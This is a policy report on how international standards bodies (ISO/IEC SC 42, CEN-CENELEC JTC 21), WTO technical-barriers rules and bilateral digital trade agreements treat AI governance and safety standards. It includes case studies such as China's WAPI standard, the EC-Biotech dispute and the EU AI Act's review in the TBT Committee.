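ISO and IEC created JTC 1, a joint committee for information technology, in 1987. According to *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a University of Oxford report, it has published some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. In 2017 JTC 1 set up SC 42, a subcommittee for AI. National standards bodies join SC 42 and send experts to draft its texts. The subcommittee has covered terminology, risk management, bias and the robustness of neural networks.

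Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks, consider how its AI systems could affect people and society, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists controls, and the organisation can leave one out if it explains why. An outside auditor can then certify the management system. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, not the safety of any particular model.

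The European bodies CEN and CENELEC run a separate AI committee, JTC 21, whose main task is to support the EU's AI Act. Under that law, once the European Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the EU's official journal, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption comes from EU law and has no effect in a WTO dispute.

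JTC 21 has fallen behind schedule. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, also went out for public comment in October 2025. JTC 21 wrote it instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 because the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the ISO standard lets an organisation manage risk in relation to its own objectives.

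That choice has a drawback under trade law. The TBT Agreement distinguishes international bodies from regional ones, and CEN and CENELEC are regional. If an EU rule follows a JTC 21 standard with no international equivalent, the rule gains no presumption under Article 2.5. If an international standard on the same subject exists but differs, another government could argue that the EU should have used the international standard.

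| Who writes the document | Who can join | Likely status under the TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies from any country | International standard |
| ITU | Governments, with companies as non-voting members | International standard |
| IEEE, an association of engineers | Individuals and companies | Disputed |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies in Europe | Regional standard |
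| A group of AI safety institutes | Governments that the group admits | Probably not an international standard |
| An industry association | Companies | Probably not an international standard |

IEEE began developing its AI standards in 2016, before SC 42 existed. They deal largely with ethics, including transparency and bias. IEEE declared in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles, but Cihon found that nobody had tested this claim in a dispute. A test method from a closed group of safety institutes could be technically better than anything from ISO, yet governments would have no duty under Article 2.4 to use it. The simplest remedy would be for the institutes to submit the method to SC 42.

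The number of standards is also a problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. The principle of coherence has had little visible effect on this problem.

### Who takes part

Experts usually join SC 42 through a national committee, and their employers pay for their time and travel, which favours large companies. The US committee, which prepares American positions on AI standards, belongs to INCITS, a standards organisation sponsored by the Information Technology Industry Council. The council is a trade association for technology companies and also lobbies governments on AI rules.

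Industry associations also campaign for the international standards system as a whole. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that international, "market-driven" standards can support many different government approaches to AI, and warns that countries' standards are starting to diverge as well as their laws. That is a reasonable worry for companies that sell in many countries. Market-driven standards also suit ICC's members because companies have more influence over a standard that industry experts draft than over a law.

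In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of Europe's JTC 21. It reported that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. Membership does not measure influence, and companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. But JTC 21 must turn terms such as fundamental rights into technical requirements, and engineers from the companies that will have to comply may not be the best people to do that alone.

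Developing countries, consumer groups, trade unions and small companies have the most trouble paying for years of meetings. Some procedures add further barriers. Cihon reported that individuals could join IEEE's AI standards projects, but only organisations that paid for membership could join its AI ethics certification programme. The leading AI research organisations could afford to attend, but they were also "conspicuously absent" from standards work in 2019.

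Kerry (2024), in *Small yards, big tents*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, argued that governments can bring in a wider range of people but that standards organisations must do most of the work of broadening participation. The organisations have not made this their first priority. In the plan that Faveri and colleagues drew up for them, broader participation is the last of five phases, by which time members would already have written many of the standards.

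### Could trade rules spread AI safety standards?

Cihon made the best-known case that international standards could help govern AI. Experts would first agree on a standard at an existing international body, so governments wouldn't have to create a new one. The TBT Agreement would then push WTO members to use the standard, and older laws that contradicted it would be open to challenge. Government purchasing would add demand, since the WTO's optional procurement agreement also encourages its members to use international standards. Multinational companies would spread the standard further. A company that must meet a standard in one large market often finds it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and then has a reason to lobby other governments to impose the same cost on its local competitors. Cihon's example was DuPont, which lobbied for a global agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United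 States had regulated them.

An earlier standard, ISO 14001 on environmental management, spread widely even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. By 2017, companies in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates. Cihon cautioned that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

He also listed limits to the trade-law part of the argument. The TBT Agreement does not require a government to regulate anything, so a country with no AI law breaks no rule by ignoring an AI standard. The agreement covers products and the processes related to them, so it excludes standards for basic AI research. Formal disputes are rare. WTO figures from 2015 showed about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns raised by other members, and six disputes. Cihon also believed Article 2.10 lets a government depart from international standards in an emergency. This seems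 to be a misreading, since the article only lets the government postpone the usual notice and comment period.

Events since 2019 support the part of the argument about companies. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, and Anthropic, a leading AI developer, did so in January 2025. No trade dispute forced them to, and the more likely reason is that business customers often ask suppliers for such certificates.

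ISO/IEC 42001 has spread, but it contains no safety threshold, such as a rule that a model must not raise a novice's success at making a pathogen by more than a set amount. It requires an organisation to decide how much risk it will accept and to manage its work accordingly, so two developers could hold the same certificate and accept very different dangers. SC 42 has also published methods for measuring some properties, such as how accurately a system classifies data, but these methods do not set a minimum acceptable score.

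One reason for the gap is scientific. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, reported that nobody yet knew how to make safety evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's result. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

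The clearest numerical thresholds appear in laws and treaty proposals instead, and they are based on computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared would apply from thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. These thresholds identify models that need scrutiny, but a model below them can still be dangerous. Some researchers want to revise the thresholds every few months, whereas an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, and ISO normally reviews it every five years.

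Trade law could therefore help spread a good AI safety standard for physical products, but there is currently none to spread. It would do less for online models. In the near term, SC 42 could do more good by standardising how laboratories run and report dangerous-capability tests than by trying to agree on a pass mark.

### When a weak standard undercuts a strict law

The rules that spread good standards can also protect bad ones. Suppose an international standard for household robots lets a manufacturer assess its own product and sell it if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. But one country's law requires an outside laboratory to test each model against a fixed limit.

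A complaining government would first cite the sardines case. The standard and the law deal with the same robots, so the standard is relevant. The standard permits a sale that the law forbids, just as Codex permitted a label that the EU forbade, and the complainant would call this a contradiction. The regulating government could answer that it had used the whole standard and added one more step. The Appellate Body left some room for this answer when it declined to give a general definition of "as a basis for".

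The complainant would then have to prove that self-assessment is an effective and appropriate way to achieve the law's aim. Much would depend on how the government had described that aim. In *US–Tuna II* the panel found that Mexico had failed to show that the dolphin standard would achieve American goals at the level of protection the United States had chosen. If a law's stated aim is just "safe robots", the complainant can reply that the standard has the same aim. The law is much harder to attack if it sets a maximum rate of serious accidents and explains why manufacturers cannot reliably measure that rate themselves.

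Even if the complainant lost under Article 2.4, the standard would still help its case. The regulating government would not have the presumption under Article 2.5, and the complainant could present the standard under Article 2.2 as a less restrictive alternative that experts from dozens of countries had already approved. Officials in a small country might weaken their draft law to avoid the cost of such a dispute.

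A standard that does not address a danger causes much less trouble for a strict law than one that sets a lenient limit, because it contains nothing relevant for the law to contradict. ISO/IEC 42001 is close to the first kind, so a government could require its management procedures and add a capability limit of its own without an obvious conflict. A future standard that set a lenient limit or declared self-assessment sufficient would be a greater threat to strict laws. Since Article 2.4 applies even to laws already in force, companies that dislike a strict law have a reason to get such a standard adopted after the legislature has passed the law over their objections.

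Governments that want strict rules should therefore send their own experts to SC 42 before the drafts are settled. Under Article 2.6, they are already expected to help write standards for the products they regulate, as far as their resources allow. They could press for a clause stating that national law may set tighter limits. They could also support standards that specify a test but let each country set the pass mark. A developer could then run one test for many markets, and each government could decide how much risk to accept.

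## What have the WTO and other trade bodies done about new technologies?

The WTO has no agreement on AI. Its members deal with the technology in committees, in a tariff agreement on computer hardware and in talks on digital trade. Governments used trade rules and trade pressure against other countries' technology policies long before AI became an issue. Two such cases from the early 2000s ended very differently.

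### Wireless encryption and modified crops

In May 2003 China issued two security standards for wireless networks and made them compulsory from December. Both relied on WAPI, a Chinese method for identifying devices and encrypting what they send, in place of the security built into Wi-Fi. *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), an account for the Information Technology Industry Council, the American industry association, describes how American companies lobbied Chinese standards and encryption officials through the summer and autumn. In November the Chinese government postponed the deadline to June 2004.

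The companies disliked the terms of access as much as the technology. Cromer (2005) reports in *China's WAPI Policy* that a foreign firm could get access to WAPI only by partnering with one of about two dozen Chinese firms chosen by the government. China said it was worried about Wi-Fi's security. Early Wi-Fi encryption did have serious flaws, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was any better.

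The US government then raised the matter at cabinet level. According to USTR, the US trade office, China agreed in April 2004 to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and work on wireless encryption in international standards bodies. China also promised to let its telephone companies choose their own standard for third-generation mobile networks.

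The United States never took WAPI to the WTO, so no panel decided whether China could set aside an international standard on security grounds or push foreign companies into partnerships with local ones. China still submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, whose members voted it down in 2006 and adopted a rival from IEEE. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Such pressure can stop an AI rule quickly, but it sets no precedent, and the rule may come back in another form.

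In *EC–Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EU had a working approval law, but a WTO panel found that between June 1999 and August 2003 the European Commission and a group of member states had in effect held up every final approval. In September 2006 the panel ruled that this moratorium had caused "undue delay", which the SPS Agreement on food, animal and plant health forbids, and it found the same in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also ruled against six EU countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because they had not based their bans on proper risk assessments.

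The EU had argued that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a regulator may take the time it reasonably needs to assess a product, but held that evolving or incomplete science does not in itself justify delaying a decision. The regulator could refuse the application or approve it with conditions. This matters for AI because the TBT Agreement also requires governments to complete conformity assessment as quickly as possible. An agency that froze all approvals until researchers had worked out how to test AI properly could face a similar complaint. Refusing a particular model and giving reasons would be safer.

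The panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe, or whether the EU may require approval before sale, a requirement the complainants had not challenged. It also declined to say whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law. Under this principle, governments may act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The ruling had a limited effect on European farming. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, the United States suspended its request to retaliate, and in 2015 the EU let its member states ban cultivation on grounds other than safety.

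### How the TBT Committee handles a draft rule

Governments raise most complaints about product rules in the WTO's TBT Committee, which normally holds three regular meetings a year, and never take them to a panel. The process starts when a government notifies a draft technical regulation, which it must do if the draft may significantly affect trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from one. The government sends the WTO Secretariat a short form that names the products and explains the aim, while it can still change the text.

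The committee recommends giving other members at least 60 days to comment. Companies can follow notifications on ePing, a public database, and pass their objections to their own governments. The regulating government must discuss written comments if asked and take them into account, but it does not have to accept them. Draft rules on conformity assessment go through much the same process.

A government that is still unhappy can raise a specific trade concern. It explains its objection to the whole committee, other members may support the objection, and the regulating government replies. The committee cannot rule on who is right, and a member can raise the same concern at meeting after meeting. WTO data for November 2024 showed about 56,000 notifications, 846 concerns and 11 disputes since the WTO began in 1995.

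A fair amount of this activity already deals with digital products. da Fonseca Azevedo counted roughly 500 notified measures by July 2024, on subjects including drones, 5G equipment, medical software and AI. Members had raised 51 concerns about digital products, about one for every ten measures. The counts are approximate because they came from a keyword search whose results were sorted by hand. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (June 2023) lists a Chinese complaint, which no other member supported, about proposed EU cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements.

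The committee has two weaknesses as a place to discuss AI. Its debates are often shallow, and the minutes record good questions but little examination of the technical merits. Governments also settle many concerns privately without publishing the result. Since 2014, the WTO's food-safety committee has offered a more structured option, in which a facilitator helps two governments resolve a concern within set deadlines and reports the outcome.

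The second weakness is that the committee deals only with goods. GATS has no comparable system for draft rules. Members must report new laws that significantly affect the services they have opened, but they may do so once a year, after the laws are in place. A government could therefore write a rule for online AI models without showing other members a draft. In the discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Benifei (2026), a member of the European Parliament, warned against treating AI as a problem of goods alone and suggested that WTO members notify and consult each other about major AI measures in the appropriate WTO bodies. This modest change would fill the largest gap in the present system.

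### The EU AI Act in the committee

The EU notified the WTO of its proposed AI Act in November 2021, nearly seven months after publishing it. The notification covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product, so the TBT committee could discuss software that the TBT Agreement may not cover. The EU listed consumer protection, health and safety among the proposal's aims, and described it as limited to "the minimum necessary requirements" for protecting safety and fundamental rights.

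In March 2022, China raised a specific trade concern asking the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system, which China considered too broad. China also wanted the EU to drop a provision giving market surveillance authorities, the officials who check products already on sale, access to an AI system's source code.

The EU replied that it had avoided tying the definition to particular technologies so that it would not go out of date, and had drawn on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It said authorities could see source code only if they gave reasons and needed it to check whether a high-risk system complied. The EU considered that this balanced safety against intellectual property and was consistent with its international commitments.

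From November 2022 China also objected to the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that developers would follow the assessment procedures in the relevant product laws, and that it had modelled the fines on those in its data protection law.

The final Act in 2024 included some of what China wanted. Legislators removed a list of programming techniques from the definition of AI and brought the wording closer to the OECD's. They kept access to source code, but only where it is necessary and other ways of checking the system have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Against China's wishes, the maximum fine rose from 6% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, although the ceiling for most other breaches fell from 4% to 3%.

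European governments and companies had also pressed for a narrower definition, and they had much more influence over the text than China did, so these changes can't be credited to the committee. The committee did make the EU explain its choices to its trading partners more than two years before the law took effect, and companies outside Europe had time to prepare.

### AI standards and the 100th meeting

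The TBT Committee also holds thematic sessions, where outside experts talk to members about a subject without negotiating. It planned one for 11 November 2025 on standards for AI and machine learning, semiconductors and GPS, according to SUFE's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025), a WTO notice republished by a Shanghai university. The programme that day also included metrology, the science of measurement, which is relevant to AI safety because a laboratory cannot certify a property that nobody knows how to measure reliably.

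The Technical Barriers to Trade Committee discussed 79 trade concerns at its 100th meeting, on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Its thematic sessions covered how bodies develop standards, data standards that let different systems work together, and 3D printing, but none was specifically about AI.

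Speakers at the 3D printing session said that the technology makes ordinary conformity assessment harder because a printed part's quality depends on many factors in its production. An AI model's behaviour similarly depends on its training data, settings and surrounding software, so a certificate for one version may mean little for the next.

Members also adopted guidelines for sharing information through voluntary notifications. These could help with AI, since governments often cannot tell whether a rule on software counts as a technical regulation. A government can notify such a rule voluntarily and, with little effort, get comments from other countries.

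### Tariffs on the hardware behind AI

The WTO's Information Technology Agreement has done more for AI hardware than any of the committee's discussions. A group of members concluded it in 1996 and abolished their tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and related products. More than 80 members now take part. In 2015 over 50 of them added 201 products to the list, including newer kinds of chips. Countries are still applying to join this expansion. The WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026) reports a request from Panama in November, and Vietnam had applied earlier in the year.

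China and Thailand sponsored a session on AI in the agreement's committee on 23 June 2026. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Ambassador LI Yongjie*, China's ambassador asked the committee to "study and deliberate on emerging AI-enabling products" (Li, 2026). The phrase means hardware that AI needs, such as chips, servers, routers and fibre-optic networks. Covering products that contain AI, such as robots, would have extended the agreement much further. Li did not put forward a list of products.

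Li also criticised export controls and warned of an "AI divide" between countries with computing hardware and those without it. China had an obvious interest in criticising export controls, since US controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The Information Technology Agreement cannot help China with this, because it removes import tariffs but does not limit export controls. Thailand's ambassador called for more cooperation on data governance, intellectual property and international standards, according to Jiao's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展*.

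Adding more hardware to the list would make AI cheaper to build and run, especially in poorer countries. It would not directly improve safety, because participants attach no conditions to how buyers use the equipment. Governments would also lose a possible way to put pressure on countries with lax AI rules. A government that has promised zero tariffs on servers cannot later raise them against such a country unless an exception in WTO law applies.

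### A UN model for products with built-in AI

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has addressed AI in products more directly. Its Working Party on Regulatory Cooperation and Standardization Policies (WP.6) helps governments bring their product rules closer together. Countries outside Europe can take part.

WP.6 uses a method called a common regulatory arrangement. Interested governments first agree on what a type of product must achieve, such as not injuring its user. They then identify international standards that meet those objectives, and decide how manufacturers should prove compliance and how authorities will check products already on sale. WP.6 had earlier applied the method to equipment for explosive environments, such as mines and oil refineries. A fault in this equipment can kill many people, and specialised international certification for it already existed.

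In 2024 the UN Economic Commission for Europe produced a voluntary, general arrangement for regulating products with embedded AI or other digital technologies. It gives governments a shared starting point for regulating something like a household robot, but leaves them to write the rules and choose the limits.

The method depends on good standards. Engineers knew what made equipment dangerous in explosive environments and how to test for it, but they often lack that knowledge for advanced AI, and a common arrangement cannot supply it. The method is more useful for ordinary products with limited AI functions, where existing safety standards already cover most of the risk. The UN commission has kept the TBT Committee informed about its AI work, so WTO members that have never attended WP.6 can still learn from it.

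### Digital trade rules, with the difficult parts left out

About 90 WTO members negotiated the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, and their coordinators circulated a settled text in July 2024. Nine participants, including the United States, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye, did not endorse it at that stage. The agreement covers electronic signatures, contracts, invoices and payments, along with consumer protection, personal data, spam and cybersecurity. It also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties.

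The agreement has no rules on AI. Negotiators also left out source code and cross-border data flows, which matter a great deal to AI companies, after the United States withdrew its support for such clauses in 2023. The agreement applies to "trade by electronic means" but doesn't define the phrase, so da Fonseca Azevedo questioned whether it covers technologies such as AI at all. Its consumer protection rules could plausibly apply to a chatbot subscription sold online, but they don't cover the chatbot's safety.

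The ban on duties became more important in March 2026, when the WTO's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed. Members had observed it since 1998 but had to keep renewing it. *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, by the sustainable development think tank IISD, reports that at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States pushed for a permanent ban, several developing countries refused, and a compromise of four to six years failed. Some developing countries had also tied the moratorium to a separate one on intellectual property complaints, which lapsed too.

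Brazil led the case for a shorter extension. It argued that AI and 3D printing were changing digital trade too quickly for governments to make long commitments, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. *MC14 in Yaoundé*, Junio's (2026) article for the World Economic Forum, called the lapse the first since 1998, though Digital Watch notes an earlier one between the 1999 and 2001 ministerial conferences.

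WTO members have never agreed on what "electronic transmissions" means. The term probably includes downloaded software, so a country could now try to charge customs duties on a foreign AI model's weights, unless another trade agreement forbids it. The moratorium's lapse does not itself impose any duty, and collecting one would be difficult because downloads do not pass through a customs checkpoint.

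At the same conference, 66 members decided to go ahead with the Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves. They account for about 70% of world trade, by Junio's figure, and the agreement will take effect once 45 of them have accepted it. China takes part, but the United States, India and Brazil do not. The group still wants to make the agreement part of WTO law, but other members have blocked this, so the participants adopted "interim arrangements".

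Those arrangements caused a dispute over the use of WTO staff. The participants asked Director-General Okonjo-Iweala to act as depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's original text and receives governments' acceptances. The job is mostly clerical, but critics thought it implied that the WTO had approved the agreement. According to Trade β Blog, Pakistan said at a July 2026 meeting of the General Council, where all members sit, that it had no problem with the agreement's substance. It objected to the use of WTO officials, including for settling disputes under the agreement, without the consent of all members. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements were operating.

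Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed her to act as depositary and that WTO rules did not prevent it, but she urged the group to resolve the matter with other members. The participants sent written answers to India's questions in September, but the argument continued. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States said she had no authority to act as depositary for an agreement members had blocked, while the EU defended her. By then the group had 67 members.

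### What consensus means for an AI agreement

The WTO normally decides by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. Its founding treaty allows votes on many matters, but members almost never hold them. The treaty requires consensus, however, to add a plurilateral agreement to WTO law, even though such an agreement would bind only the governments that sign it.

One country can therefore stop an agreement that most members want. By March 2026, 129 members had joined a plurilateral agreement to simplify investment procedures. Türkiye dropped its objection in Yaoundé, which left India as the only opponent, according to IISD, but the agreement still did not become WTO law. India argued that such deals weaken the organisation's basic principles, and wanted legal safeguards first. It has since circulated a paper on what those safeguards should be, so it may be open to some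 compromise.

An AI safety agreement would be far more controversial than one on investment paperwork. The United States, China and India could each block it, and so could any small country that feared it would keep its companies out of foreign markets. To get every country to agree, negotiators would probably have to remove the strictest terms, as the e-commerce group did when it left out source code and data flows.

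A smaller group could follow the e-commerce example and make an AI agreement outside WTO law. Ordinary treaty law would bind its members, but they would probably face the same objections if they asked the WTO to administer the agreement or settle their disputes. They would do better to set up their own secretariat and arbitration from the start.

Governments can avoid needing consensus on a new agreement by changing their own schedules of commitments. Participants in the Information Technology Agreement did this with their tariffs, and a group of members did it with the 2021 rules on services regulation. GATS Article XVIII lets governments make additional commitments on matters such as standards and licensing. Governments could use it together to promise that AI tests will follow published criteria, or that regulators will consider foreign test results. This route can still be slow, as India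 and South Africa held up the services rules until February 2024.

Schedules are poorly suited to promises to make domestic AI developers safer, though. They record how a government will treat foreign suppliers, and their benefits generally go to all WTO members, including those that promised nothing in return. This works for tariff cuts, which help the country that makes them, but less well for costly safety rules, because a country that didn't adopt the rules would get the same market access without paying for them.

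Guidance from the TBT Committee is the most realistic option inside the WTO. Like new treaty obligations, it needs consensus, but governments agree to it more easily. In 2024 the committee adopted guidelines on choosing conformity assessment procedures, and it could add advice on AI, such as when a developer needs to repeat a test after updating a model. The advice might eventually carry legal weight, as the committee's Six Principles on international standards did, so governments may negotiate even voluntary wording with a future dispute in mind.

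None of the larger options is likely to advance soon. On 30 November 2026, Okonjo-Iweala told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. In the meantime, consensus decision-making gives cautious governments some protection, because a majority cannot adopt a new WTO rule against AI safety testing over their objections.

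## What do the AI clauses in trade agreements commit governments to?

Since 2019, some governments that cannot agree on AI at the WTO have written clauses about it into smaller treaties. Most of these clauses commit governments to exchange information, cooperate, or try to adopt sensible AI policies. The best-known ones do not limit what an AI system may do or require a safety test before release.

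### The first AI articles

The free trade agreement that China and Mauritius signed in October 2019 is one of the earliest to mention AI, but it does so only in passing and does not require either government to do anything about AI.

The first full articles on AI came in 2020, in two agreements that Singapore helped to negotiate. One is Article 8.2 of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded and Korea joined in 2024. In its opening paragraphs, the governments "recognise" that AI is spreading and needs ethical and governance frameworks, but this recognition creates no duty. The article then says that the governments "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. When they adopt such a framework, they must also try to consider internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency,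 fairness and human-centred values.

That list closely follows Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that the government first published in 2019. The principles suit a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The article does not define "safe."

DEPA's dispute procedure covers the AI article, although it excludes several others, including those on cross-border data flows and the location of computing facilities. A government could therefore take another to arbitration for neglecting AI governance, but the complaint would probably fail. If New Zealand had no AI framework, for example, it could answer that it had consulted companies and studied foreign guidelines, and an arbitrator would struggle to find that it had not tried.

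Australia and Singapore used firmer wording in their Digital Economy Agreement of August 2020. Under Article 31 they "shall cooperate" on AI by sharing research and industry practices, promoting responsible use and encouraging commercial opportunities. Refusing all cooperation would breach this duty, but each government need only cooperate in line with its own policies, so it decides how much to do. The article uses the weaker "shall endeavour" for governance frameworks, and it refers to international principles without naming any.

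The United Kingdom signed its first digital economy agreement in February 2022, also with Singapore. According to *UK and Singapore sign Digital Economy Agreement*, an article by the British industry association techUK, the agreement has binding commitments on data but only "cooperative elements" on AI. The agreement's AI article also favours risk-based regulation and industry-led technical standards. This wording would give some support to a country that relies on standards written by companies, but less to one that wants to set its own fixed limits.

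Singapore's agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom each amend an older free trade agreement. The dispute procedures in those older agreements apply broadly, so a panel could probably hear a complaint about the AI articles.

| Agreement | What governments must do about AI | Principles or standards named | Does dispute settlement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China–Mauritius (2019) | Nothing specific | None | No AI duty to enforce |
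| DEPA (2020) | "Shall endeavour" to promote AI governance frameworks | Explainability, transparency, fairness, human-centred values | Yes |
| Australia–Singapore (2020) | "Shall cooperate" on research and responsible use; "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks | International principles, unnamed | Probably |
| UK–Singapore (2022) | Cooperate and try to develop frameworks | International principles and industry-led standards, unnamed | Probably |
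| EU–Singapore (2025) | "Affirm" that a separate partnership is the main framework for cooperation | None | Yes, but the clause requires almost nothing |

### A stronger clause in a footnote

The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement on 7 May 2025, and it took effect on 1 February 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade* (2026). The treaty text, the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade*, has no article on AI. It mentions AI in only two places, and the less prominent mention has more legal force.

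The more visible mention is in Article 14, where the EU and Singapore affirm that their Digital Partnership is "the key framework for digital cooperation" in areas such as AI. They signed that partnership in February 2023, and it is separate from the trade agreement. Under the article, they also "shall exchange information" on regulation that affects digital trade. AI is not on the list of topics for this exchange, though the list ends with any other matter relevant to digital trade.

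The other mention is in a footnote to Article 5, on data. Article 5 forbids either side from restricting cross-border data transfers in certain ways, such as by requiring companies to store data locally or forbidding them to process it in the other side's territory. A government may still do these things to achieve a legitimate public policy objective. The footnote's examples of such objectives include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

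Suppose the EU forbade companies to process in Singapore certain data about dangerous viruses, because an AI model trained on the data might help someone design a pathogen. Singapore could complain that this breaches Article 5. The EU could answer that it was protecting AI safety, which Singapore could hardly dispute as a legitimate aim because both sides have agreed that it is one. The EU would still have to pass tests of discrimination and necessity like those in the WTO's general exceptions. Singapore might ask why the EU allowed the same work in other countries, or why it could not check who received the data instead.

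The footnote helps a government that already wants to act, because it removes one possible argument in a dispute, but it does not require any government to make AI safe. The treaty's article on source code refers to the same list of objectives, so officials can also cite AI safety as a reason to demand access to a program.

Some articles that never mention AI matter as much to a regulator. Article 8 bars either side from requiring prior authorisation for a service solely because the supplier provides it online. A footnote still allows authorisation on other policy grounds, so a law requiring safety approval for powerful AI models would not breach this article just because customers use them over the internet.

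Article 23, on standards and testing, borrows its definitions from the TBT Agreement, which leaves out services. But in emerging areas of shared interest, it extends cooperation to services relevant to digital trade, which could include an online AI model. The EU and Singapore must try to promote international standards for such services and to use arrangements for recognising each other's test results. On request, each side must also try to encourage its own bodies to provide information about such standards and tests. These duties partly fill the gap that the TBT Agreement leaves for online AI.

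The dispute procedure covers the whole treaty, including Article 14. This makes little difference to cooperation on AI, because a government that has "affirmed" a partnership has already complied with the clause. A company cannot rely on the treaty in court, because under Article 42 it gives private persons no rights.

### Canada and Korea

The EU and Canada concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after starting them. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes rules on cross-border data flows, electronic contracts and signatures, spam and consumer protection. The agreement is not yet in force. Lawyers must still check the text and translators must put it into all the EU's languages before the Commission can send it to the Council and the European Parliament.

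Neither the Commission's account of the contents nor Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) mentions a clause on AI. The Canadian government lists seven areas in which it wanted to keep its ability to regulate, including privacy, cybersecurity and national security, but not AI. The list is a summary, so the treaty might still protect AI rules in a footnote, as the Singapore agreement does. Kroet (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*, that source code was still unsettled in August.

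Canada and the EU already cooperate on AI through a separate Digital Partnership. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) announced the first meeting of the partnership's council, in Montreal on 8 December 2025. According to EUbusiness, an online news service, the two sides wanted to work more closely on AI standards, regulation, skills and adoption. Trade negotiations did not start until March 2026, so the trade agreement cannot have caused this work.

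The EU has a similar pair of arrangements with Korea. In 2022 they agreed on a digital partnership that covers AI, and in March 2025 they concluded talks on a digital trade agreement. Keeping AI cooperation in the partnership lets officials change its agenda every year without amending a treaty, but either side can also let the work stop without breaching a trade commitment.

### Does the ASEAN agreement require AI safeguards?

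The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. During the negotiations, the ITU, a UN agency, claimed in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the agreement would be the first trade pact to "require" shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models across the region. If that were true, it would go much further on AI safety than the agreements described so far.

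The source cited in the ITU report does not support its claim about testbeds and high-impact models. *Why ASEAN's new Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a game-changer*, an article by ASEAN's secretary-general (Kao, 2025), describes the future pact as binding and promises "forward-looking cooperation on emerging technologies", but mentions neither testbeds nor high-impact models.

ASEAN's official documents also describe more modest commitments on AI. In its framework for the negotiations, ASEAN (2023) placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics" and aimed to set up mechanisms for regulatory cooperation, so that standards and rules could keep up with the technology. When the talks ended in May 2026, a statement by the chair of the negotiators listed AI among the areas the agreement covers but mentioned no specific duty on AI (ASEAN, 2026).

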